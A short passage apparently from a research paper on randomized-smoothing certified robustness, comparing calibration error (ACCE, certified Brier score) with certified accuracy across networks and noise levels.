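The ACCE and the certified Brier score ranked all the networks, original and fine-tuned, almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Both scores tend to get worse as certified accuracy at large radii rises. SmoothAdv and SmoothMix aim for large certified radii, so a developer who picks a network by its certified accuracy at a large radius will tend to pick a badly calibrated one.

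At small radii, raising the noise level $\sigma$ loses less certified accuracy per point of ACCE reduction than ACT does. At a radius of 0.20, one of Salman and colleagues' networks with $\sigma = 0.12$ has a certified accuracy of 75.8% and an ACCE of 0.278, while another with $\sigma = 0.25$ has 70.5% and 0.205. The second network's certified accuracy is five points lower and its ACCE is seven points lower, a reduction about ten times as large as fine-tuning achieved at that radius.
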